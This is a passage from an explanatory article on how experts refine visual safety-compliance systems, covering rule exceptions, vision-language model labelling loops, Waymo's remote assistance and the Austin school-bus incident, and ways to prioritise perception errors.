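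Another objection is that experts state rules they don't follow. A supervisor may insist on 3 m but let experienced workers come closer. Ripple-down rules partly avoid this problem because the expert judges a real scene and names a visible difference between cases, rather than stating a general principle. That difference may not be the expert's real reason, but it only has to separate the cases correctly.

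Safety rules, though, should not always be based on what people do. The recordings show that drivers often follow too closely, but that doesn't mean the safe distance should be shorter. Similarly, the rule should forbid drivers from jumping down from rolling forklifts even if supervisors regularly let them. Observed behaviour can reveal mistakes in a formula, but the person responsible for safety has to set the limit.

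The most serious objection is that a rule tuned on past cases may fail on new ones. Retesting offers little protection because it uses the same cases that shaped the rules. For example, if the driver who climbed down had been on a forklift rolling at 0.3 m/s and the seated driver had been travelling at 2 m/s, the officer could have chosen "slower than 0.5 m/s" as the distinguishing feature instead of the foot. That rule would have passed every retest but raised a false alarm whenever a seated driver drove slowly into a loading bay.

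The errors are also likely to skew toward missed violations, because the method depends on someone noticing a wrong verdict, and false alarms are easier to notice. A pathologist who reads every report sees both kinds of error, but a safety officer who responds only to alarms sees only the false alarms. Over the years, exemptions would accumulate and make the rule more lenient without anyone having decided that it should be. A single exemption that is too broad can do more harm than many bad masks. To catch missed violations, the officer also has to review a random sample of scenes with the verdict "complied".

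A site can test each new exception on its archive before using it. The software would apply the exception to the past month's recordings and list every verdict that changes, and the officer would check a random sample of them. If all the verdicts in a sample of 60 are correct, the share of wrong ones among all the changed verdicts is probably below 5%. A larger sample, or a second person's approval, would be sensible for exceptions that turn "violated" into "complied". The archive only covers situations that have already occurred, so a site that buys a new type of forklift or changes its routes should repeat the test on new recordings.

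## Can experts refine rules in plain language for a vision-language model?

A vision-language model can check an image against a rule written in ordinary language. An expert could then refine the rule by adding a sentence to the model's instructions (the prompt), without learning formal logic. But it is hard to predict what else the new sentence will change. An exception in a formal rule affects only the cases that meet its condition, whereas the model processes the whole prompt for every image, so a sentence about drivers could change its verdict on a pedestrian.

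Ng and colleagues built a complete process of this kind around CompliVision, their dataset of traffic, construction and warehouse images. Each image comes with five sets of written rules, taken mainly from American workplace regulations and Australian road rules. The model assigns one of the three verdicts directly from the image and rule, without masks or measured distances. This makes new rules easy to add, but the expert has no computed distance, such as 2.9 m, to check.

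### How the system chooses cases for a person

The system uses two prompts to get each verdict from the model. The short one requests only the verdict. The longer one also tells the model to check whether the rule applies, think step by step, and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. If the two verdicts differ or the confidence is low, a person labels the case.

Otherwise the model's own verdict becomes the training label, which takes no human effort but may be wrong. The software adjusts the confidence assigned to each machine label by comparing the image with groups of cases that people have labelled. If the most similar group has the same rule and verdict, the label's confidence stays the same or rises, and if not, it falls.

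Ng and colleagues began with 1,500 pairs in each domain, each consisting of an image and a rule set. They trained LLaVA, a fairly small open model, on a mixture of human and machine labels, then used the improved model to sort the next batch. After three more rounds, the training set had about 4,000 pairs. In the traffic domain, the share of new pairs sent to a person fell from 58% in the first round to 25% in the second and 3% in the third, then rose to 4% in the fourth.

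This fall may mean that the model became more accurate, or only that it became more confident. Before the last round, it judged 89% of the traffic test pairs correctly. At that rate it would misjudge about 110 of the next 1,000 pairs, but only 38 went to a person, so at least 70 or so wrong verdicts probably entered the training data as machine labels.

A confidence score that the model writes itself may be unreliable here. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) cites evidence that step-by-step prompting makes vision-language models overconfident, because their probabilities reflect agreement with their own reasoning instead of what the image shows. Comparing the model's answers to two prompts helps because it doesn't rely on that score. But both prompts go to the same model, so a worker it can't detect will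 be missing from both answers.

### How an explanation joins the prompt

The person can also write down why a verdict is wrong. The feedback loop then works like this:

1. The software finds the expert comment attached to the most similar earlier image and adds it to the prompt, if the images are similar enough.
2. The model gives a verdict and explains it.
3. If the case still looks uncertain, the expert writes a comment, and the model tries again with that comment in view.
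4. If the expert accepts the new answer, the software adds the comment to the prompt provisionally and reruns earlier cases.
5. The comment stays if the earlier cases remain stable. Otherwise the software removes it.

In a demonstration, the model classified a kneeling man in a yellow vest as compliant because he appeared to be wearing a helmet and goggles. With feedback in the prompt, it changed the verdict to "violated" and correctly identified his headwear as a cap, not a helmet.

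For the forklift rule, the safety officer might write, "A driver seated in the cab does not count as a person near the forklift." The rerun would show whether the model still returns "violated" for the pedestrian standing 2 m away. Ripple-down rules also involve retesting stored cases, but retesting matters more for free text because no structure limits which verdicts a comment can affect.

The published procedure doesn't specify how many verdicts may change before a comment counts as unstable. If no changes are allowed, one borderline image could block a useful comment, but allowing even a few could let the verdict on the pedestrian change. It would be safer to list every changed verdict for the expert and reject any comment that cancels a confirmed violation. The explanation prompt took about 2.4 seconds per pair, so rerunning 1,500 pairs after each comment would take about an hour on similar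 hardware.

Looking up comments on similar images keeps the prompt from filling with irrelevant ones. In a separate study, *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (2026), Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues gave a model the most similar cases from a library of 1,040 annotated construction photographs. On 260 new images, their full system reached 93.9% precision (the share of reported hazards that were right) and 89.6% recall (the share of real hazards it found). Retrieving similar images contributed more to its reliability than any other component.

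### How many labels the process needed

Ng and colleagues score the models mainly by macro-F1. F1 is a balanced average of precision and recall for one verdict, and macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. Macro-F1 is more informative than accuracy here because "not applicable" is so common. Across the whole dataset, a model that always answered "not applicable" would have an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.25.

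| Training method | Traffic | Construction | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for every pair | 0.837 (4,035 labels) | 0.838 (3,995) | 0.750 (4,000) |
| All four rounds, with machine labels for the rest | 0.842 (1,054) | 0.839 (1,362) | 0.875 (1,246) |
| Opening round only | 0.795 (863) | 0.768 (1,008) | 0.773 (961) |
| Opening round with explanations | 0.843 (863) | 0.808 (1,008) | 0.840 (961) |

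The numbers in brackets show how many human labels were used. In traffic and construction, about a quarter to a third of the labels gave practically the same result as all of them. The differences between these scores are too small to rank the methods. Each test set has 500 pairs from 100 images, and in traffic the model with all the human labels got 448 pairs right, while the one with 1,054 labels got 446.

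In the warehouse column, a model trained on 961 human labels and 539 machine labels beat one trained on 4,000 human labels by 12 points. Extra correct labels shouldn't make a model worse, so the fully labelled run probably went badly for some other reason, such as stopping too early. The result is therefore not a reason to label less. It also suggests that scores can vary by several points between training runs.

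Explanations raised macro-F1 by 4 to 7 points with the same number of labels. In traffic, this made up for omitting the three later rounds, but in the other two domains the later rounds helped more. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the experts' comments. When Ng and colleagues added a request to the short prompt for the untrained model to explain its verdicts, its average macro-F1 rose from 0.427 to 0.497 without any expert comments.

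Writing an explanation also takes longer than labeling a pair. In the traffic case, explanations replaced 191 labels, so they saved people time only if writing them all took less time than labeling 191 pairs. The study does not report how long either task took.

A site that wants to know whether feedback has improved the explanations themselves should have people judge them. In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to describe hazards in homes. GPT-4o scored the model's written answers 10.4 points higher after the training than before, while human judges scored them only 2.4 points higher.

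### Simulated savings and a real mine

The 66% to 74% reduction in labels was simulated. People had already labelled the entire dataset, and the experiment used a human label only where the selection method required one. This is a normal way to compare selection methods and shows which labels the model needed, but it doesn't measure anybody's working time.

The percentages leave out the 1,000 human-labelled pairs per domain that Ng and colleagues used for validation and testing. A new site would need its own. If these pairs count, the reduction in human labelling falls from 74% to 59% for traffic, to 53% for construction and to 55% for the warehouse. The cases that go to a person are also likely to be harder than average. If each took twice as long as an average pair, the 1,054 traffic labels would take about half the time of labelling all 4,035 training pairs, although they are only a quarter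 of the number.

The images are stock photographs found by searching for particular hazards. Many show a clear violation or clear compliance, which makes them easier to judge than a site's own footage. Distant workers are harder to see, though, because the researchers shrank the images to 336 by 336 pixels. A worker who covers 200 pixels of a million-pixel frame would cover about 23 at that size. Rules that depend on what happened earlier are also harder to check from a single photograph. For example, one road rule forbids pedestrians to start crossing on a red light, but a photograph of someone halfway across doesn't show the colour of the light when they stepped off the kerb.

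The training and test images also come from the same collections, so a high score doesn't show that the model would work at a new site. *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026) notes that public construction-safety benchmarks often lack expert-checked tests for changes of time and place.

A deployment in an underground mine better shows how feedback works in practice. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, trained a small vision-language model to choose from a fixed list of 35 safety rules or report no violation. Inspectors reviewed uncertain predictions and typical failures, and corrected 500 labels in each of four rounds. The model assigned exactly the right rule to 69.8% of events before the corrections and 77.2% after them, while a version without the new labels scored 69.9%.

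The system then monitored ten cameras for four months. It showed inspectors its best guess when its probabilities clearly favoured one rule, and three candidates otherwise. A person had to confirm every violation before it went on record. Of 96 confirmed violations, the system alone found 64, routine human monitoring alone found 7, and both found 25. The system had more time to find violations, since it ran all day while the inspectors covered 18 hours.

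The 96 violations don't include any that both the system and the inspectors missed. If the two had found violations independently, the total would have been about 89 × 32 / 25 = 114, which leaves about 18 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because some violations are hard for both to see, such as those involving a worker in a dark corner.

Wu and colleagues plausibly argue that inspectors can correct a rule number more easily than they can revise a written explanation, although they didn't time the two tasks. But a corrected label doesn't include the reason for the correction. If an officer dismisses an alarm about a driver with the label "no violation", the model needs many such examples to learn that drivers are exempt, whereas the officer could state the exemption in one sentence. Labels seem better suited to correcting repeated mistakes in recognising objects or actions,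 and sentences to adding conditions that the rule lacks.

### What happens to exceptions?

Missing conditions are mostly exceptions, and CompliVision offers little evidence about those. Ng and colleagues removed the clauses with "except" or "unless", though one exception remains in the construction rule on ladders, which allows an uneven surface if the ladder is secured. The guidelines for annotators restored some exceptions. For example, firefighters may not need a helmet. The model's written rule doesn't mention firefighters, so the model has to infer this exemption from labels or comments. The scores therefore can't show how well it would follow an exception written by an expert.

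*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated rules from a food safety code, a building code, a social media company's content standards and an advertising code. One method puts the rule's text in the prompt and asks for violations. The other, GUARDEN, has a language model divide each rule into yes-or-no checks joined by "and", "or" and "not". A second model criticises the division until it is satisfactory. Other software then looks for the objects, text and spatial relations that each check requires, and the logic combines the answers.

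| Rules | F1 with rule text only | F1 with separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 45.4 | 84.4 |
| Construction safety | 78.6 | 86.4 |
| Social media content | 26.6 | 69.0 |
| Advertising content | 57.1 | 74.9 |

The advantage was smallest in construction, the domain most like the warehouse. In all four domains, GUARDEN held up best as the rules gained conditions and exceptions. These scores come from Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model, and the strongest current models would probably do better with the text alone. The paper shows individual mistakes by larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but both are several versions old.

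A change in British advertising rules shows how an expert's revision would pass through such a system. Before 2022, a gambling advertisement broke the code if it appealed more to children than to adults. The revised rule forbids any strong appeal to children, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit it. GUARDEN turned the new wording into

violation = (appealing character ∨ appealing text ∨ appealing advertisement) ∧ ¬ protective steps

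and its verdict on a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot changed from acceptable to unacceptable, in line with the regulator's rulings. The forklift rule would become "moving, and a person within 3 m, and not in the cab". The safety officer could write the exemption in plain language and then see exactly where it landed in the logic. This seems a better arrangement than a growing prompt for any rule that has exceptions. It can't supply an exemption that nobody has written, though, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reason from precedents or expert judgement.

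### Checking masks against written guidelines

Plain-language rules can also specify what a mask should include, such as whether a forklift's mask includes its forks. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) uses the labelling instructions of Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars. Under these instructions, for example, a pedestrian's label includes an umbrella or handbag but not a shopping cart, and a person on a bicycle is labelled as a cyclist.

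The system first picks the eight guidelines most relevant to the image. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, called the Worker, finds the pedestrians, and a segmentation model draws their masks. Another copy, the Supervisor, compares the masks with the guidelines and lists missing objects, wrongly included ones and poor outlines, citing the guideline for each. The Worker makes the corrections, and the cycle runs two to four times. The Supervisor works from the written guidelines without extra training, whereas the AI verifiers for SAM 3 learned their task from millions of human answers.

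Gemini's average IoU on 101 images was 0.69 when it received all the guidelines and worked in a single pass. Selecting the relevant guidelines and dividing up the image raised the average to 0.74, and adding the Supervisor's corrections raised it to 0.81. An expert's detailed instructions help only if the model can use them, and other systems could not. Grounded SAM, which finds objects from short phrases, scored 0.75 when it received only the word "pedestrian" and 0.20 with the full guidelines.

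Vats and colleagues selected the 101 images by hand because many of Waymo's human labels didn't match the company's guidelines. Labelers sometimes applied a rule in one frame but not in another from the same scene. Selecting by hand was necessary for a fair test, but it made the test small, and the researchers had to decide which images had correct labels. The experiment also didn't test whether the masks change correctly when an expert edits a rule, because the guidelines' content stayed fixed.

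Such an edit can go wrong when two guidelines conflict. In one failure, the guidelines included small items that a pedestrian carries, explicitly including umbrellas, but excluded objects larger than 2 m. The system judged an umbrella to be too large and left it out. It can't measure 2 m reliably, and it had no instruction on which guideline took priority. Vats and colleagues suggest ranking the guidelines. It would also make sense to measure the object's size in separate code and give the model the result.

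The process costs about $0.009 per image, or $9 for a thousand, which is cheap for preparing training data. For a camera that records 864,000 frames a day, it would cost about $7,600 a day, and the model calls alone would take around nine seconds per image.

### Checking the operator's own labels

A model can also use written rules to catch an expert's mistakes. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for mobile robots on construction sites. The site's schedule marks each active work zone as "hard", which the robot must not enter, or "soft", which it should avoid if it can. If an operator marks an open lift shaft as soft, the robot may drive through that zone.

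Before the robot plans a route, GPT-4o reads the schedule's notes on each active soft zone. It checks them against four safety rules, which cover temporary structures, unprotected edges, active work and unstable surfaces, and gives the zone a hazard score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 or more closes the zone.

The test had eight cases, one dangerous and one harmless for each of the four rules. The researchers deliberately labelled the four dangerous zones as soft. The model closed all four, with average scores between 0.92 and 1.00, and left the four harmless zones open, each with a score of 0. Its decisions were the same in all eight repetitions.

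Such a test can show that the mechanism works and gives consistent answers, but it can't establish an error rate. A check that catches only 47% of dangerous labels would still catch four out of four about 5% of the time. The 64 scores don't change this, because scoring the same case eight times doesn't show how the check would handle a different one. To be reasonably sure that the check catches more than 90% of such mistakes, the team would need to see it catch 29 different ones in a row.

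The cases were also favourable to the model, because the notes described each hazard accurately and only the label was wrong. A hurried operator might get both wrong, or leave the note blank. The model reads the notes and not the camera's images, so it would miss an open shaft that nobody had written down. A harder test would use real schedules with vague or incomplete notes, and dangers described in words that don't appear in the rules.

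The design's most useful feature may be that the model can only make a label stricter. If the model is wrong about a soft zone, the robot takes a longer route or refuses a task, but it never enters a zone that a person has closed. A warehouse could apply the same limit to a vision-language model that reviews its safety log. The model could send a scene marked "complied" to the safety officer for review, but only the officer could withdraw a "violated" verdict.

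## What happens when a person must resolve an ambiguity while the system is running?

Rules and masks can't settle every scene in advance, and a car in traffic may need an answer within seconds, too soon for several experts to judge the scene separately and settle their differences. Operators of driverless cars therefore use remote assistance. The car sends a question and live images to a remote worker, who replies with information or advice while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, by contrast, the remote worker steers and brakes.

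### How a car gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where cones are set out in an unusual pattern. The car sends a human agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D view of what the car has detected. The car then takes the agent's answer into account when it chooses a path. In more complicated situations, the agent can propose a path or ask the car to use a particular lane.

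Seven American companies described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. In Motional's letter, a robotaxi stops and sends a remote agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

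Waymo's letter gives the average time from question to answer as "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent spends looking, but sets no deadline. Waymo's cars don't always stop before they send a question, and they sometimes send one when they could confidently proceed without help. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question itself before the agent replies.

All seven companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check works well for paths because the car's sensors can detect an obstacle. A car has more difficulty checking an answer about a fact, such as whether a bus's signals are on, when its own uncertainty about that fact prompted the question.

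Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, disputes the idea that remote agents only advise. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. A reported Waymo mishap involved an agent doing this. Waymo says its software is always in charge. Both can be true, because the software carries out the manoeuvre but the agent's answer can determine which manoeuvre that is.

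### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer of this kind. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody on board, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had gone by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the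 same, but there was no crash.

The car had therefore done the right thing before the agent replied. The agent's answer made the outcome worse, assuming the car would otherwise have waited for the bus to finish loading.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". The preliminary report doesn't describe the images on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at them, or whether the software offered any reply besides yes and no. The agent may have misread the scene, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. Automation bias isn't an obvious explanation, because the car had stopped as if the signals were on and the agent's answer contradicted this. It is also unclear why the car followed the answer when its own cameras could see the bus.

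According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the investigation could take 12 to 14 months from its start in January 2026, so the final report would come in early 2027. No further findings appear to have come out by mid-November 2026. Until they do, it is sensible to follow Koopman, who discusses possible improvements in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* without trying to name the cause.

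### The recall and the recall query

Waymo cars had already passed stopped school buses in 2025, for a different reason. The company explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are meant to stay stopped for a school bus, but also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars waiting for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking a priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's signals were still on.

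The remedy made the cars give priority to staying still. Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Violations continued after that. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software remedy. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The NTSB is separately investigating the agent's answer on 12 January.

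Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras.

How Waymo compares with human drivers is also disputed. The company's chief safety officer told CBS News that Waymo performs more safely around school buses than human drivers, and that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the Austin district. That total doesn't show which is safer, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's violation rate was perhaps ten times the human rate.

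### What the Senate inquiry found

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on remote assistance by Senator Markey's office, draws on letters and follow-up answers from seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their agents help. Waymo was the only company with agents abroad. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but do not need an American one.

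The refusal to disclose the number of requests is probably the most serious of these problems, because outsiders can't calculate an error rate without it. The concern about overseas staff may be justified in general, but it doesn't explain the Austin case, in which the agent was in Michigan.

The inquiry also compared latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

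A car at 30 mph travels 4 m in 300 milliseconds, so a signal delay of that length is a serious problem for anyone steering it remotely. The delay matters less when the car is stationary, because the agent takes much longer to look at the scene than the signal takes to arrive. It still matters if the scene changes, for example if a bus extends its stop arm just after the agent has looked. The car should therefore check the scene again before acting on any answer.

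Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The case shows that the cars can't be relied on to reject bad advice, though not how often they follow it.

### One question or several?

The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that the lights were off, or that the agent couldn't see them. Separate questions about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms would be clearer, especially if the agent could also answer "can't see". The agent would then report only facts about the scene, and the software could apply the rule.

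Separate answers would also be easier to check. If the car has tracked a school bus for ten seconds and the agent says it isn't one, the software can pinpoint the disagreement. Three questions take longer than one, but a few extra seconds matter little when the car has already stopped.

A free view of the scene lets the agent notice things the question leaves out, such as a child running towards the bus. But it takes longer to inspect and can mislead. An agent who sees four cars drive past a bus might conclude that the bus's signals are off. Nobody has established whether that happened in Austin. A reasonable compromise would be to show narrow questions next to the live video, with a button for reporting any other danger.

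### What should the car do while it waits?

Staying still is a good default in front of a school bus, because the law requires it and the bus will soon leave. It works less well when many cars need help at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes how some robotaxis blocked others during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's software can treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation first. During a blackout, there can be more requests than agents can handle.

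In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If every car sent a question at the same moment and each answer took 20 seconds, the last car would wait about 14 minutes:

3,000 × 20 / 70 ≈ 857 seconds

The real wait could be longer because agents may answer only the types of request they are certified for. Stanford CIS suggests that operators may need to free particular cars first to clear a jam. In a first-come, first-served queue, the car that is blocking ten others could be near the end.

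The system's default should therefore depend on what could go wrong while it waits for an answer. If it treats the forklift in the dark aisle as moving until a supervisor responds, it risks a false alarm rather than an injury.

### A second opinion before the riskier action

A wrong "Yes" about the school bus makes the car wait unnecessarily, but a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for "No".

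The letters don't give error rates for agents, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the car's software gives a 90% probability that the signals are on, and agents answer correctly 98% of the time. After one "No", the probability that the signals are on is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

This risk is far too high for the car to proceed, even though the agent is rarely wrong. A second agent would help more if it shared fewer errors with the first.

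| Evidence | Probability that the signals are on |
|---|---|
| The car's software alone | 90% |
| One agent answers "No" | 16% |
| Two agents answer "No", with independent errors | 0.4% |
| Two agents answer "No", with about half of their errors shared | 9% |

In the last row, the video misleads every agent in 1% of the scenes with active signals, perhaps because a lorry hides the lights and stop arms. A second agent watching the same video can't correct that error. A view from another camera might reveal it, and the car's software might also detect it by checking the scene again when the car starts to move. If the software then detects an extended stop arm, the car should stop again, whatever the agents have said.

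Requiring a second agent's answer only when the first says "No" would limit the extra work. As in mask review, the second agent shouldn't see the first answer. If the two disagree, the car should stay where it is. During a blackout, the operator would need a different rule for questions about dark junctions, because double-checking would lengthen the queue.

### Logging and testing the answers

Investigators can't explain a mistake like the one in Austin from a log that contains only the question and the answer. They also need the images the agent saw, how long the agent took, the software's own estimate and the car's next action. May Mobility records its agents' screens, which preserves the most important evidence, what the agent saw. Aurora records each session from the moment the agent opens the software and links the recording to that agent.

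NHTSA was already interested in such evidence before the Austin case. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, requested video of any remote assistance in school bus incidents. NHTSA also asked what criteria an agent or the car uses to decide whether to pass a stopped school bus, and how Waymo changes the agents' interface.

Waymo logs and regularly audits its agents' answers, and measures their correctness and handling time, but its letter gives no results for correctness. Waymo (2025) reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD independently audited its remote assistance programme and found it consistent with the industry's best practice. This is useful evidence about training and procedures, but an agent can follow a good procedure and still give a wrong answer.

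Planted cases could also measure the agents' error rate. The operator would add recorded scenes to the agents' normal queue without sending the answers to a car. Waymo already uses recorded events in training, so it has suitable material. If agents correctly answered questions about 300 different school buses with active signals, their error rate on such scenes would probably be below 1%. The operator could also vary how long agents have to answer. If they were much more accurate with fifteen seconds than with five, they should get the longer time whenever the car can safely wait.

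## Where does an hour of expert time do the most good?

An expert could spend an hour redrawing masks, answering live questions, auditing old verdicts or rewriting a rule. The best choice depends on which errors change verdicts and how many later cases a fix will affect.

### Tracing errors to verdicts

Suppose a warehouse has collected 50 wrong verdicts. An engineer can trace each one by replacing the pipeline's outputs with correct ones, one step at a time, and rerunning the rest. If an expert's mask changes the verdict from "violated" to "complied", the mask was at fault. If the verdict is still wrong, the engineer enters the measured distance next. If it is wrong even with every scene fact correct, the rule is at fault. Some correct verdicts are worth testing too, because errors can cancel out and hide a fault.

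The link can also be calculated in advance from a detector's error rates. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this for a car approaching a stretch of pavement. The car must stop just before the pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. The error rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each label for each true class. In the paper's example, the detector labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 of 15 cases, as another object in two and as empty pavement in three.

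For every position and speed, the method looks up what the car would do after each label and gives that move the label's probability. This produces a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Standard software then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that satisfy the temporal-logic rule.

One case is simple enough to work out by hand. The car starts at its top speed of 10 units, can slow by one unit per step, and has to brake at all ten steps to stop in time. It also slows down for "other object", so that label does no harm in the first nine steps. After "empty" it keeps up its speed and can no longer stop in time. At the last step, only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability of stopping is therefore

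(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

(The paper prints 0.895, a slip of the decimal point.) The same formula gives the effect of removing each kind of error:

| Errors corrected | Pedestrians labelled correctly | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 9% |
| All "other object" errors | 80% | 11% |
| All "empty" errors | 87% | 87% |

The "empty" errors are only slightly more common, but removing them does far more good. Someone reviewing this detector's output should therefore look for pedestrians labelled as empty pavement and leave most other mistakes alone.

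The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the detector gave the same label at every step, the car would stop 67% of the time. For an alarm that needs only one correct detection, persistent errors are worse than independent ones, because a model that misses a worker in one dark frame may miss that worker in all of them.

Badithela and colleagues also question the habit of tuning safety systems for recall. A detector that reports pedestrians more readily makes the car stop more often for people, but also more often when no one is there, which their rules forbid. Neither a more sensitive nor a less sensitive setting satisfies all the rules, so someone has to decide how much each violation matters.

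A chapter of Badithela's thesis, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, turns the calculation round and asks how good the detector must be. The system requirement is that the car behaves correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units. Simulations of the car's controller show that this probability is at least 1.58 × TP − 0.622, where TP is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. Combining the two gives

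TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

with a minimum of 0.6. The detector must find 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 unit, 71% at 5 units and 60% from about 7 units onwards. For other obstacles, 30% is enough. The requirement is looser further away because the designers chose to allow more failures there, and a different choice would change these figures.

The chapter also tests a detector for laser scans on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The detector correctly labelled about 64% of the pedestrians within 10 m, far below what the example requires at close range. According to the thesis, combining several sensors and tracking people from frame to frame should improve the results.

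Engineers have used the same approach for aircraft. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from a safety analysis of the whole system and derives a limit of 2 in 10,000 on the probability of missing a particular sign during one taxi operation. The limit applies after the software has combined its detections, so missing the sign in one frame doesn't necessarily count as a failure.

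### How average accuracy can mislead

Standard detection scores treat a missed parked car 50 m away in the next lane like a missed vehicle 10 m ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required braking is

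a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

where Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing, R is the distance and t is the reaction time. With a closing speed of 10 m/s and a reaction time of 0.3 s, an object 10 m away requires 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. At 50 m, it requires a comfortable 1.1 m/s².

Kaul and colleagues score each detection of an object that isn't there by multiplying the average unnecessary braking it causes by how long it lasts. On the cars in nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more of these false detections than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but AB3DMOT's caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total by this measure.

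Across the detectors and datasets that Kaul and colleagues tested, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors. The rest still need sorting, because the method ignores lanes. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were outside the driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, but say the scores can't be used to certify a system as safe. The scores are still useful to an expert who has one hour and thousands of errors to choose from.

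Developers can also concentrate training on the errors that matter. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes two inaccurate boxes around a truck. The more dangerous one places the truck too far away and covers too little of it. Further training that accounted for such differences reduced collisions in models that learn perception and driving together.

Some averages are misleading because they count the wrong unit. If five people are waiting at a crossing, the car will stop even if the detector finds only one, so counting four misses makes the system look worse than it is. Badithela's thesis instead scores scene facts, which are statements such as "there is a pedestrian". But if the statement covers everything within 10 m of the car, it can be scored as correct when the detector finds someone behind the car and misses someone in front. Scoring narrow sections about as wide as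 a car avoids much of this problem. Within 10 m, in areas that contained only pedestrians, the detector was right 72% of the time for whole rings and 65% for narrow sections. For the forklift rule, the natural unit is a pair of one person and one forklift.

### Visionary Co-Driver: expert checks at both ends

To find out whether segmentation errors cause wrong risk judgements, experts need to check both on the same scenes. *Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. The system warns drivers about people at the roadside who might step out. Vision models find the people, pavements and roads, other software describes the scene in words, and GPT-3.5, an old language model, decides who poses a risk.

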